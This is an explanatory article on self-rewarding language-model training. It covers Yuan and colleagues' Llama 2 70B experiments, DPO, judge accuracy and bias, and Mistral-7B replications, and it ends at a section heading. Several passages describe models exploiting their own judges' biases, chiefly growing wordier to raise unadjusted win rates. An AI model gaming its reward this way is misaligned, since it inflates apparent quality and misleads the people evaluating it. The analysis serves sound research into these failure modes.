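# How self-rewarding training depends on the starting model and its seed data

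## How a model is trained on its own grades

Self-rewarding training is a method for improving a large language model with the grades it gives its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt and then grades them. Its developers train it to favour the answers it graded higher, then repeat the cycle with the new model. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

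The usual way to fit a model to people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Yuan and colleagues object that the human comparisons limit the result, and that the reward model stays frozen while the language model trains. In their method, one network both writes and grades the answers, so its grading changes whenever it is trained.

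A model can learn from its own grades if it is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. This may well be the case, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next, and picking the best of four may be easier than writing the best one every time. If it isn't easier, the grades carry no information, and training leaves the model no better or makes it worse. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting model.

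### Where the model starts

Every language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict text. A base model may contain plenty of knowledge and still be a poor assistant. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) show the base model LLaMA-13B answering a request for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life. It repeats a phrase about the money supply three times. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations, explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

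Vicuna is an instruction-tuned model. Developers make such models by training a base model on prompts paired with good replies, and often then on human preferences between replies. An instruction-tuned model may therefore reflect many human judgements before self-rewarding training begins, and nobody lists those judgements among the experiment's inputs.

Researchers supply seed data before the first round. Seed instruction data consists of prompts with good answers, and seed judging data consists of example gradings. In each grading, the input contains the grading instructions, a question and an answer, and the target output is a short justification followed by a score. Yuan and colleagues call these two sets IFT and EFT data, respectively. They don't consider the judging set strictly necessary, because grading is another instruction that a model trained to follow instructions can at least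 attempt. People or a stronger model can write either set.

Yuan and colleagues call the base model M0. M1 is that model after ordinary supervised training on the seed data, and M2 and M3 are the models after one and two rounds of training on self-assigned grades.

### One round, step by step

The prompts for a round can come from an existing collection, or a model can write new ones that imitate the seed examples. The current model then produces several answers to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues use four, with some randomness in word choice so that the answers differ.

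The same model then grades each answer, given the question and a set of grading instructions. The instructions used by Yuan and colleagues award one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, being useful, being clear and well organised, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of at most 100 words and ends with the total score. The same answer can get a 3 on one reading and a 4 on the next, so Yuan and colleagues have it grade each answer three times and average the scores.

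Suppose the four answers to a prompt have average scores of 2.67, 3.33, 3.33 and 4.67. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, with the 4.67 answer marked as better, and the other two go unused. If all four answers score exactly 4, the prompt yields no pair and is discarded. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 4 therefore produces very little training data, even if each 4 is reasonable.

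Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on the surviving pairs. The resulting model both writes and grades the answers for the next round. It needs no new grading examples between rounds, but its grading still changes because training on answers updates the same weights it uses to grade.

Instead of scoring one answer at a time, a judge can compare two answers and choose the better one. Comparing every pair among four answers takes six comparisons, or twelve if each pair is shown in both orders. Showing both orders is a sensible precaution, since Zheng and colleagues found that judges often favour whichever answer comes first. Scoring answers singly takes less computation but is coarser. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell when an answer makes appropriate use of what is known about the user, scores from 1 to 5 left more than a third of the pairs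 tied, although one answer in each pair was better by design. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also cites work in which models agree with people more closely when they compare answers than when they score them.

Comparing answers side by side also has a weakness, which is that the judge can be swayed by style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) took pairs that a judge had already decided and rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers side by side, and in 9% when it scored them separately. Neither format is reliable in general, and two experiments may get different results only because they use different formats.

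A model can also grade its own answers without grading instructions. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself assigns to it.

### What DPO does with a pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. The exact solution is to multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

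Read backwards, the solution expresses the reward through probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model gives to that answer, and π_ref the same for the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues then assume, as most work on preferences does, that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term that depends on the prompt cancels in the difference, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

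$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here y_w is the better answer, y_l is the worse one, and π_θ is the model in training. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before the training, so g(y) is the amount by which training has changed the logarithm of an answer's probability. The average runs over all pairs, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with both changes measured against the reference model.

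At the start the two models are identical, so g is 0 for both answers and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues use, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one raises the quantity inside σ to about 0.139 and lowers the loss to about 0.626. A smaller β would allow the model to drift further for the same reward.

The loss uses only the order of the two answers' scores, so a pair scored 5 and 1 counts as much as a pair scored 4 and 3.67. The loss also doesn't depend on whether that order is correct. The update gives more weight to pairs that the model being trained currently ranks the other way, so a wrong label can change the model more than a correct label that matches its current ranking.

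The model writes both answers in every pair, so apart from the prompts, the only new information it gets from each round of training is which answer the judge preferred.

### Three meanings of "a capable starting model"

A starting model can be capable in several ways that might help this training. It may write good answers, so that at least one of the four is worth choosing. It may grade well, so that it chooses that one. Or it may already be instruction-tuned, in which case it will probably write and grade better than its base model would, because it has learned from human judgements that somebody else collected.

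Models that write better also tend to grade better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compares models from several families on mathematics, general knowledge and code, and finds a strong correlation between how accurately a model answers and how accurately it judges. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) distinguishes this pattern across models from whether a single model's judging matches its own writing. Earlier work found considerable mismatches within single models. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary maths problem when given the problem alone, but misgraded answers to it after reading other models' wrong answers.

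Self-rewarding training depends on how well the judge compares answers from the same model. The judge has to rank four such answers to the same question, and these will often be close in quality. A model could be far better than other models at grading in general and still be very bad at ranking these answers.

A base model, which has had no instruction tuning, may fail as a judge because it can't tell good answers from bad, or only because it doesn't follow the grading instructions and never outputs a usable score. A modest amount of seed data might fix the second problem without helping with the first.

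### What a wrong grade costs

The simplest measure of a judge is its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two answers in the same order as a trusted reference, such as human raters. If a judge orders each pair correctly with probability p and its mistakes are random, then a wrong label cancels a right one on average, and the net signal per pair is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

| Judge accuracy | Right labels in 100 pairs | Wrong labels | Net correct labels |
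|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 78.7% | 78.7 | 21.3 | about 57 |

Yuan and colleagues report that M1 agrees with human rankings 78.7% of the time. A judge that agrees 60% of the time provides about a third as much signal.

The same factor, 2p − 1, appears in a theoretical bound. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a version of DPO that corrects for labels flipped at random with a known probability ε. Under simplifying assumptions about the model, it proves that the error after training on n pairs is at most on the order of 1/(1 − 2ε) times the square root of d/n, where d is the number of parameters. Since ε is 1 − p, 1 − 2ε equals 2p − 1. To keep the bound the same, a judge with 78.7% accuracy needs about three times as many pairs as a perfect judge. A judge with 60% accuracy needs 25 times as many, and at 50% no number of pairs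 is enough.

So making up for random mistakes takes a lot more data, but a self-rewarding model can always write more answers. Unfortunately, the mistakes of real judges aren't random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains, in discussing human raters, that networks often tolerate a good deal of random noise in their labels, while systematic noise pushes errors in a consistent direction and ordinary training doesn't remove it.

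The standard example is a judge that favours longer answers. Suppose the judge with 79 right labels and 21 wrong ones made all 21 mistakes because it preferred the longer answer. Suppose also that the longer answer wins about half the time among the 79 right labels, so the model learns nothing about length from them. The net signal for quality is still about 57, but the 21 wrong labels also form a signal in favour of length, and nothing cancels it. More pairs from the same judge only make the length signal clearer.

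Repeated rounds of training strengthen the judge's preference for long answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes how long answers that win in one round are reinforced in the next, so the model's answers keep getting longer. The judge's preference for an assertive or flattering tone could compound in the same way.

The judge also tends to favor its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that in a medical evaluation every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, even when authorship was hidden. The size of this bias is disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reruns four well-known studies and attributes most of the measured bias to judges' uncertainty on hard questions, though some of the bias remains. In self-rewarding training, a uniform bonus for the model's own answers would do no harm,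 because the model writes all four answers and the bonus cancels out. The danger is that the judge favors whatever is most typical of the model, including its typical mistakes. If the model fails to recognize an error both when writing and when judging, it will pass that error every time.

For this reason, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human-written answers can be misleading. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring "self-reward fidelity", or how closely the model's grades of its own current answers agree with a trusted outside grader's. Fidelity can fall from one round to the next even if the grading instructions stay the same, because both the answers and the judge have changed.

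### Measuring the gain

The final test doesn't always reveal the judge's faults, because it is usually scored by another language model. The usual test is AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. For each instruction, an evaluator based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the model's answer is better. The plain win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

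This evaluator is also biased toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model's ordinary answers with answers it gave under different instructions. The model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. A self-rewarding model that had learned only to write longer answers could therefore show a large gain.

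Their remedy is a regression that predicts the evaluator's preference from three terms:

$$\text{logistic}\big(\text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction difficulty}\big)$$

The length-controlled win rate is the average of the fitted regression's predictions over the 805 instructions, with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. On this measure, the same two instructions about length produce 41.9% and 51.6%, a much narrower range. The measure corrects only for length, so if the judge and the evaluator both prefer confident prose, a model that learns to write that way would still appear to improve. When a paper reports both win rates, the length-controlled one is the better guide.

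Even if that figure rises, the cause may be unclear. An instruction-tuned model may improve in the loop because of its grading, its writing or preferences that its developer trained into it earlier. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to run the same loop on a base model and its instruction-tuned version, or add seed judging data and change nothing else. The cases need to show which of the three kinds of capability matters, and what the seed data adds that the model didn't already have.

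## Llama 2 70B and its human-written seed data

The first self-rewarding experiment started from Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter base model that Meta released in 2023. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, published the results in January 2024. The experiment used human judgements at several points, and the paper gives enough detail to estimate what some of them contributed.

### What people supplied

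The human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote several replies to the same prompt and ranked them. The seed instruction data consists of 3,200 English prompts that open a conversation, each with a reply that people had ranked first, so it reflects human judgement as well as human writing. The baseline is Llama 2 70B after supervised training on these 3,200 examples alone.

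The seed judging data took more work because Open Assistant has rankings but no scores out of five or written justifications. Yuan and colleagues had the baseline grade the ranked answers, and kept only the gradings whose scores put the answers in the same order as people had. The most common score was 4, so they also discarded some of the gradings that gave it. That left 1,630 gradings for training, none of which overlap with the instruction data.

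The baseline model wrote all of these gradings, and the human rankings determined which ones it would learn from. If its rankings had never matched the human ones, this procedure would have produced no seed judging data, however many rankings people had collected. The filter also does not check the justifications, so a poorly argued grading could pass if its scores put the answers in the right order.

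The conference version of the paper includes one of these gradings. Someone had answered the question "Who are you?" by explaining that they were an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant to help train Open Assistant. The answer received one point out of five, for relevance. Although it was honest, it didn't receive another point because it wasn't written from an AI assistant's perspective, which is one of the criteria in Yuan and colleagues' grading instructions.

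Supervised training on both sets turns Llama 2 70B into M1. The researchers had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to 256 test prompts, showing it each pair in both orders, and counted a tie when its two judgments disagreed. M1 won 30.5% of these comparisons against the baseline and lost 30.9%. The grading examples thus had little effect on how well M1 wrote answers, and any later benefit probably came from improving the grades it gave.

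### The gains

On AlpacaEval 2, M1 had a win rate of 9.94%, M2 reached 15.38% and M3 reached 20.44%. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta instruction-tuned from the same base model using more than a million human annotations, scored 13.87%. In the conference version, Yuan and colleagues added a fourth round that raised the win rate to 22.97%. This gain of 2.53 points was about half as large as each of the previous two, and they expected the gains to run out.

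The answers also got much longer, averaging 1,092 characters for M1, 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. These win rates aren't length-controlled, so longer answers may account for some of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found that each successive model had a larger advantage over the baseline. This is some evidence of a real gain, though the sample is small and they were judging their own method.

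The model's maths improved little, if at all. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. The maths score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, rose from 3.05 to 3.50. The researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They also suspected that Open Assistant has too few reasoning prompts.

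### Training without the grading examples

Yuan and colleagues ran the loop again without the seed judging data to find out what it contributed. This second run started from the baseline, which had been trained on the 3,200 good answers but no gradings. The model generated its own preference pairs for two rounds, from the same number of new prompts as in the main run.

When used as a judge, the baseline sometimes didn't give a score in the required format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. As a result, most prompts yielded no usable pair.

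| | With grading examples | Without grading examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable pairs, first round | 3,964 | 541 |
| Usable pairs, second round | 6,942 | 429 |
| Wins and losses against the baseline after one round | 49.2% and 14.5% | 46.5% and 18.8% |
| Wins and losses against the baseline after two rounds | 62.5% and 9.8% | 50.4% and 16.8% |

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" says that the models trained without grading examples "lag far behind". This is fair after two rounds, when the model trained with grading examples won 38.7% of GPT-4's direct comparisons with the model trained without them and lost 16.8%. But after one round, the model trained with them won 34.8% and lost 28.5%, a difference of about 16 prompts out of 256, which could easily be chance.

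I find this the most surprising result in the paper.

The run without grading examples still made most of the main run's first-round gain, with about a seventh as many pairs. A 70-billion-parameter base model trained on 3,200 good answers could apparently judge well enough to improve itself once. The grading examples made a clear difference only in the second round, when the run without them had 429 pairs to learn from and the main run had 6,942.

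The grading examples changed both the number of pairs and the accuracy of the labels, so this comparison can't show why they helped. A rough calculation suggests that the number mattered more in the first round. The baseline ordered answers as people did 65.1% of the time, and M1 did so 78.7% of the time. If p is this rate of agreement, the net signal per pair, 2p − 1, was 0.30 for the baseline and 0.57 for M1, which is about 1.9 times as much. M1 also produced 7.3 times as many pairs. In the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, but even then the larger number gives a factor of 2.7. These accuracies were measured on answers that people wrote, however, and the judges may have been more or less accurate on the model's own answers.

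Yuan and colleagues don't report two runs that could have settled the matter. One would train M1 on a random 541 of its 3,964 pairs, to show what better labels achieve with the same number of pairs as the baseline. The other would give the baseline more prompts until it also had 3,964 pairs. If the baseline then caught up, the main benefit of the seed judging data would be saving computation.

Matching the main run without grading examples could take considerable extra computation. Yuan and colleagues report using about 5,000 new prompts in the first round and about 15,000 in the second. By that count, roughly 79% of the main run's prompts gave a usable pair in the first round and 46% in the second. For the baseline, which had no grading examples, the rates were about 11% and 3%. It would have needed some 37,000 prompts to match M1's first-round total, with four answers to each prompt and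 three gradings of each answer.

The researchers had also removed some of the most common scores from the seed judging data, which pushed M1 toward using more of the scale. Part of the benefit might come from this rebalancing, which could be a simpler remedy because it doesn't depend on human rankings. They didn't test rebalanced gradings without the human filter, so it's unclear how much the rankings added.

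A separate experiment shows that highly graded answers can't replace preference pairs, even in large numbers. Yuan and colleagues expanded the supervised training data with 11,254 answers that the model had graded a perfect 5, with no worse answers for contrast. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. The 541 pairs from the weaker judge helped far more, although there were only about a twentieth as many.

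### How much the judge improved

Yuan and colleagues tested each model's judging on Open Assistant answers held out of training. The test set has 531 examples, or 541 in the conference version, with an average of 2.85 ranked answers per question. They report five measures of agreement with people.

| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy on pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
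| Full order of a question's answers matches | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

Judge accuracy rose by 16.6 points in all, with 13.6 from the seed judging data and 3.0 from two rounds of self-training. Self-training improved the judge even though the training pairs contained almost nothing that looked like a grading task. The researchers suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, and that this improved its grading too.

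The 3.0-point gain from self-training is weak evidence. If each of the 531 examples contains one answer, the test covers fewer than 200 questions and perhaps 500 pairs, so the gain amounts to about 15 pairs. The paper gives no margins of error.

Measured by the two correlations, however, most of the improvement came from self-training. Both correlations measure how well the judge's scores follow the human ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. The Spearman correlation rose by 0.026 with the seed judging data and by another 0.070 over the two rounds of self-training. By this measure, about a quarter of the improvement came from the seed data, compared with about four-fifths by judge accuracy. Whether the seed data produced most of the improvement therefore depends on the measure, and the measures may differ because of how the researchers counted ties.

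### Ties and the wording of the grading instructions

Yuan and colleagues first tried grading instructions from earlier work on filtering training data. These describe five levels of quality and ask the judge to choose one. For example, a 3 is for a helpful answer that reads as though it came from a blog or a search result, and a 5 is for a perfect answer from an AI assistant. The baseline's judge accuracy was 26.6% with these instructions and 65.1% with the ones they settled on, which have the judge add up points for separate qualities.

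Changing only the wording of the instructions raised accuracy by 38.5 percentage points, nearly three times the gain from the seed judging data. The researchers' explanation is that the baseline had difficulty breaking a choice among five descriptions into smaller questions, which the points-based instructions do for it. Whatever the reason, a starting model's judging ability depends on how the instructions are worded. The researchers compared the two sets of instructions on the same human-ranked test answers that they used to report accuracy. Their choice of wording therefore also relied on human judgement, and the 65.1% may be slightly too high as a result.

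The judge's accuracy of 26.6% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, and confusion alone is unlikely to produce so low a figure. Ties could explain it if they counted as errors, since a judge that gave every answer a 4 would then have an accuracy of zero. Yuan and colleagues define accuracy as how often the judge and the human ranking agree on the order of a pair, but they don't say how they count ties in the judge's scores.

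M3 must often have given the same score to answers that people ranked differently. It matched the full human order 14.3% of the time, although its accuracy on pairs was 81.7%. With an average of 2.85 answers per question, a judge that ranked the answers at random, with no ties, would match the full order at least a fifth of the time.

The Kendall correlation, roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, helps to show how the researchers treated these ties. If ties counted as errors, M1 would have put 78.7% of pairs in the right order and at most 21.3% in the wrong one, so its correlation would be at least 0.57, but the reported value is 0.253. Giving ties half credit leads to the same mismatch. If ties counted as correct, the five-level instructions would have produced the wrong order in 73.4% of pairs and a correlation of −0.47 or lower, but the reported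 value is −0.16.

The accuracy figure probably leaves out tied pairs, since that would fit both cases. But it would also mean that the baseline gave fewer ties than M1 on the test answers, which is odd for a judge whose scores bunched at 4 during training. The researchers may also have averaged the correlations question by question, which would make this comparison less reliable.

If tied pairs were left out, the 26.6% means that the baseline, under the five-level instructions, misordered nearly three-quarters of the pairs it didn't tie. The negative correlations also indicate that it was wrong more often than right. Training on such labels would probably have made the model worse, and using more pairs would have sped up the decline.

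It would also explain why the two measures divide the judge's improvement so differently between the seed data and self-training. Accuracy would then measure how often the judge is right when it scores two answers differently. This is close to what matters in training, where ties produce no pairs. The correlations also fall when the judge gives answers the same score. On this reading, the seed judging data mostly made M1's verdicts more accurate, and self-training mostly helped later models distinguish more of the answers.

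### Other outside help

The loop also relied on two instruction-tuned models besides the one in training. One of them, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts from eight examples at a time, six from the seed instruction data and two from prompts it had already written. It determined what the model practised on but supplied neither answers nor grades. Yuan and colleagues used it for convenience, and they checked by hand whether M1, M2 and M3 could write prompts themselves. All three produced new prompts in each of 30 trials, although M2 and M3 tended to answer them as well. Llama 2-Chat could therefore probably be replaced, but the researchers didn't run the loop without it.

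The researchers used Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to decide when to stop training. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared each copy's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous copy's. Its verdicts never became training labels, and a handful of stopping decisions can't teach a model much about good answers, but they can limit the harm from flaws in the model's own grading. If the model had started to exploit a quirk in its grades and Claude 2 had preferred the earlier answers, the researchers could have kept an earlier copy. The reported gains therefore come from a self-rewarding loop with an outside model checking for decline, and a loop that had to choose its own stopping point might do worse.

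### A single setting

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that they ran the method "in a single setting". They left later work to test how the effect changes with more rounds and with more or less capable models. They also don't report a run that starts from Llama 2-Chat, though they used that model to write the prompts. Such a run would have shown what the loop adds to a model that has already learned from a million human annotations. Other researchers have since tried the method on much smaller models, including Mistral-7B and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

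## Mistral-7B from two starting points

In February 2025, a group of researchers ran the self-rewarding loop on two versions of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. One was the base model after a small amount of instruction tuning, and the other was Mistral-7B-Instruct, the company's own instruction-tuned version. After three rounds, neither had clearly improved on scores adjusted for response length. The researchers suspected that the models couldn't judge responses well enough, and their runs with other sources of labels mostly support this.

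### Seed data for the two starts

The lightly tuned model learned from 5,000 examples in Alpaca, a public set of instructions that an OpenAI model had answered, and from the 1,030 examples in LIMA, which people had selected for quality. It also learned from 2,000 gradings of Open Assistant answers. To make these, the researchers took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score both with the points-based grading instructions from Yuan and colleagues. They kept a pair's gradings only if the preferred answer scored higher.

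This seed judging data looks at least as good as the 70B model's, since there is more of it and a capable instruction-tuned model wrote it. If good grading examples were enough to make a good judge, this model should have become one.

Mistral-7B-Instruct also received grading examples before its first round. The researchers call both models M0 at this point, so their M0 corresponds to M1 in the 70B experiment.

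Each round used 5,000 Alpaca prompts, with four answers to each. The lightly tuned model produced 3,696, 3,588 and 3,646 usable pairs in the three rounds, from about 73% of prompts, and the Instruct model produced 3,075, 2,957 and 3,168, from about 61%. These rates are far above the roughly 11% in the first round for the 70B model without grading examples, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain what went wrong here.

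### Three rounds of self-judging

| | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light start: length-controlled win rate | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Light start: plain win rate | 6.35% | 7.33% | 7.58% | 7.22% |
| Light start: average length in characters | 965 | 1,027 | 1,125 | 1,192 |
| Light start: MT-Bench | 5.68 | 5.53 | 5.61 | 5.55 |
| Instruct start: length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
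| Instruct start: plain win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Instruct start: average length in characters | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The Instruct model, the stronger of the two starting points, mostly came to write longer answers. Its answers grew 85% longer, and its length-controlled win rate ended only half a point above where it began. Its plain win rate rose by 12.3 points, slightly more than the 70B model gained over its first two rounds. In the last two rounds, the plain win rate rose by 2.4 points while the length-controlled one fell by 2.7.

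The lightly tuned model gained almost nothing on any measure. Its MT-Bench score fell from 5.68 to 5.55, but this means little. Two of the researchers' other runs began by tuning Mistral-7B on the same Alpaca and LIMA examples, without gradings, and the resulting models differed by more than that, scoring 5.58 and 5.41.

The changes in length-controlled win rate are also small. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.25 to 1.40 points for the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of models trained from Mistral-7B-Instruct. That figure covers only the variation between test instructions, and retraining the same model would add more variation. The Instruct model's first-round gain of 3.2 points may be real, but the lightly tuned model's gain of 1.9 points and each of the later declines could easily be due to chance.

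The verdict on the Instruct model also depends on how reliable the length correction is. Dubois and colleagues found that the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models, from 0.94 to 0.98. But in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from a model, and may give poor estimates for one that has become much wordier. The Instruct model's figures could therefore be off by a few points in either direction. An error large enough to hide a real 12-point gain seems unlikely, but the researchers give no MT-Bench scores for this model that might confirm this.

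### How well the models judged

The researchers tested both judges on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Excluding ties, the lightly tuned model picked the better answer about 50% of the time and the Instruct model about 60%.

If only 50% of the labels are correct, they carry no net signal. If 60% are correct, the Instruct model's 3,075 first-round pairs would be worth about 123 perfectly labelled pairs under the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved.

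That calculation assumes random mistakes, but the Instruct model's answers grew longer, which suggests that its mistakes weren't random. *RM-Bench* (2024) compared reward models on pairs in which the better answer was concise and the worse one wordy. Reward models that picked the concise answer more often tended to produce language models less biased toward length. The Instruct model probably did badly at such comparisons, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

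RewardBench is only a rough guide to how useful a judge's labels are. *AIR* (2025) trained models on labels from two graders, one scoring 94.3 on RewardBench and the other 84.0. Models trained on the lower-scoring grader's labels did better, by an average of 1.4 points across several tests. RewardBench's items also differ from the judge's task, which is to rank four of its own answers to an Alpaca prompt. Still, a judge that scores 50% is far below even the weaker grader in *AIR*, and it would have to be much more accurate on its own answers for the loop to work.

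The researchers also compared the judge with the same model's DPO-implied reward, which grades an answer by how much training has raised its probability. The two disagreed on roughly half the pairs, as they would if the judge were guessing, even if the implied reward were perfect. The researchers take the disagreement as evidence that self-generated labels are unreliable, but it adds little to the accuracy figures and doesn't show that the implied reward is bad.

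The implied reward was more accurate than the prompted judge on RewardBench, and where the two agreed, their labels were more accurate than those from either signal alone. Agreement with random verdicts wouldn't make a label more reliable, so the judge's verdicts probably carried some information, but too little to train on.

### Other labels for the same model

If poor judging limited the lightly tuned model, it should improve when its labels come from somewhere else. The researchers trained three such versions for three rounds each. One used the DPO-implied reward, and another used Skywork-reward-7B, an external reward model trained on outside preference data. The third used the researchers' own method, which trains the model to make its internal signals agree.

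| Source of labels | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | MT-Bench, M0 to M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% | 5.68 to 5.55 |
| DPO-implied reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% | 5.58 to 5.91 |
| External reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% | 5.41 to 5.80 |
| Consistency method | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% | 5.39 to 6.18 |

The percentages are length-controlled win rates. With the external reward model, the lightly tuned model gained nearly 2 points in every round, or 5.7 in all. It still trained on its own answers, so those answers must have differed enough in quality to be worth comparing. This is the best evidence that judging was what limited the model's improvement, because little changed besides the labels. The run used 4,000 pairs per round, compared with about 3,600 for the prompted judge, but that difference is too small to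 matter much.

The run with the implied reward gained 3.5 points, which suggests that the labels needn't come from outside the model. None of that gain came in the first round. At that stage the model had received supervised tuning but no preference training, so the implied reward could only reflect how the tuning examples had changed the model's probabilities.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar comparison in *Spread Preference Annotation*, using an earlier version of Mistral-7B. They first trained the model on 2,000 outside preference pairs, which brought its length-controlled win rate to 9.03%. Three rounds with a prompted judge raised this only to 9.28%. With PairRM, a reward model trained on about 500,000 pairs, it reached 11.87%. With the implied reward it reached 14.41%, or 15.39% when the training also gave less weight to doubtful labels. The prompted judge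 again helped least, though it was a separate copy of the model tuned on gradings made from the 2,000 pairs, so training with it wasn't strictly self-rewarding.

In a more controlled test, one model at 10.57% trained for one more round on labels from different sources. Labels from the implied reward raised it to 15.08%, and labels from PairRM raised it to 13.57%. Grading answers by their probability alone, without comparing it to the probability before training, raised it to 12.83%. All three sets of labels helped, but the best result was more than 2 points above the worst.

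The two experiments give opposite results on whether the implied reward or an external reward model is better, but the difference may be noise. When Kim and colleagues repeated their method with three different samples of seed pairs, the length-controlled win rates after two rounds were 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%, so the choice of seed pairs alone can produce a gap of 2.6 points. The February 2025 paper reports no repeated runs, and its implied reward and external reward model are only 1.8 points apart. The external model's 5.2-point lead over the prompted judge is less likely to be noise.

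A third experiment shows that changing the source of the labels isn't always enough to beat self-judging. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* started from Zephyr-7B-beta, a version of Mistral-7B that had already been through DPO on a public preference dataset. Self-judging raised its length-controlled win rate from 12.69% to 15.36% in the first round, but the second round lowered it to 14.14%. Over the two rounds, the plain win rate rose from 10.71% to 17.89%. The implied reward raised the length-controlled win rate to 20.71%, but that run also penalized long answers and mixed in some of the original preference pairs. Without those two changes, the implied reward reached only 13.32% after one round, compared with 15.36% for self-judging. Adding the length penalty alone raised this to 18.88%.

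So the implied reward had much the same bias toward length as the prompted judge, and correcting that bias accounted for most of the gain. In the self-judging run, as in both Mistral runs of February 2025, the length-controlled win rate rose in the first round and then slipped. Any one of these declines could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all three are.

The same paper measured how often different graders agreed with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implied reward agreed on 69.8% of pairs, and an external reward model trained on 555,000 preferences agreed on 65.6%. This seems to conflict with *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), which found implied rewards consistently worse than purpose-built reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers a reason for the weakness. DPO changes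 the probabilities of particular words, so it can lower the implied reward of an answer that says much the same thing as a preferred one in different words. A model's own answers tend to share its usual phrasing, so a model grading them may largely avoid this problem. That would reconcile the results, but none of these papers tests it.

### What else the consistency method changes

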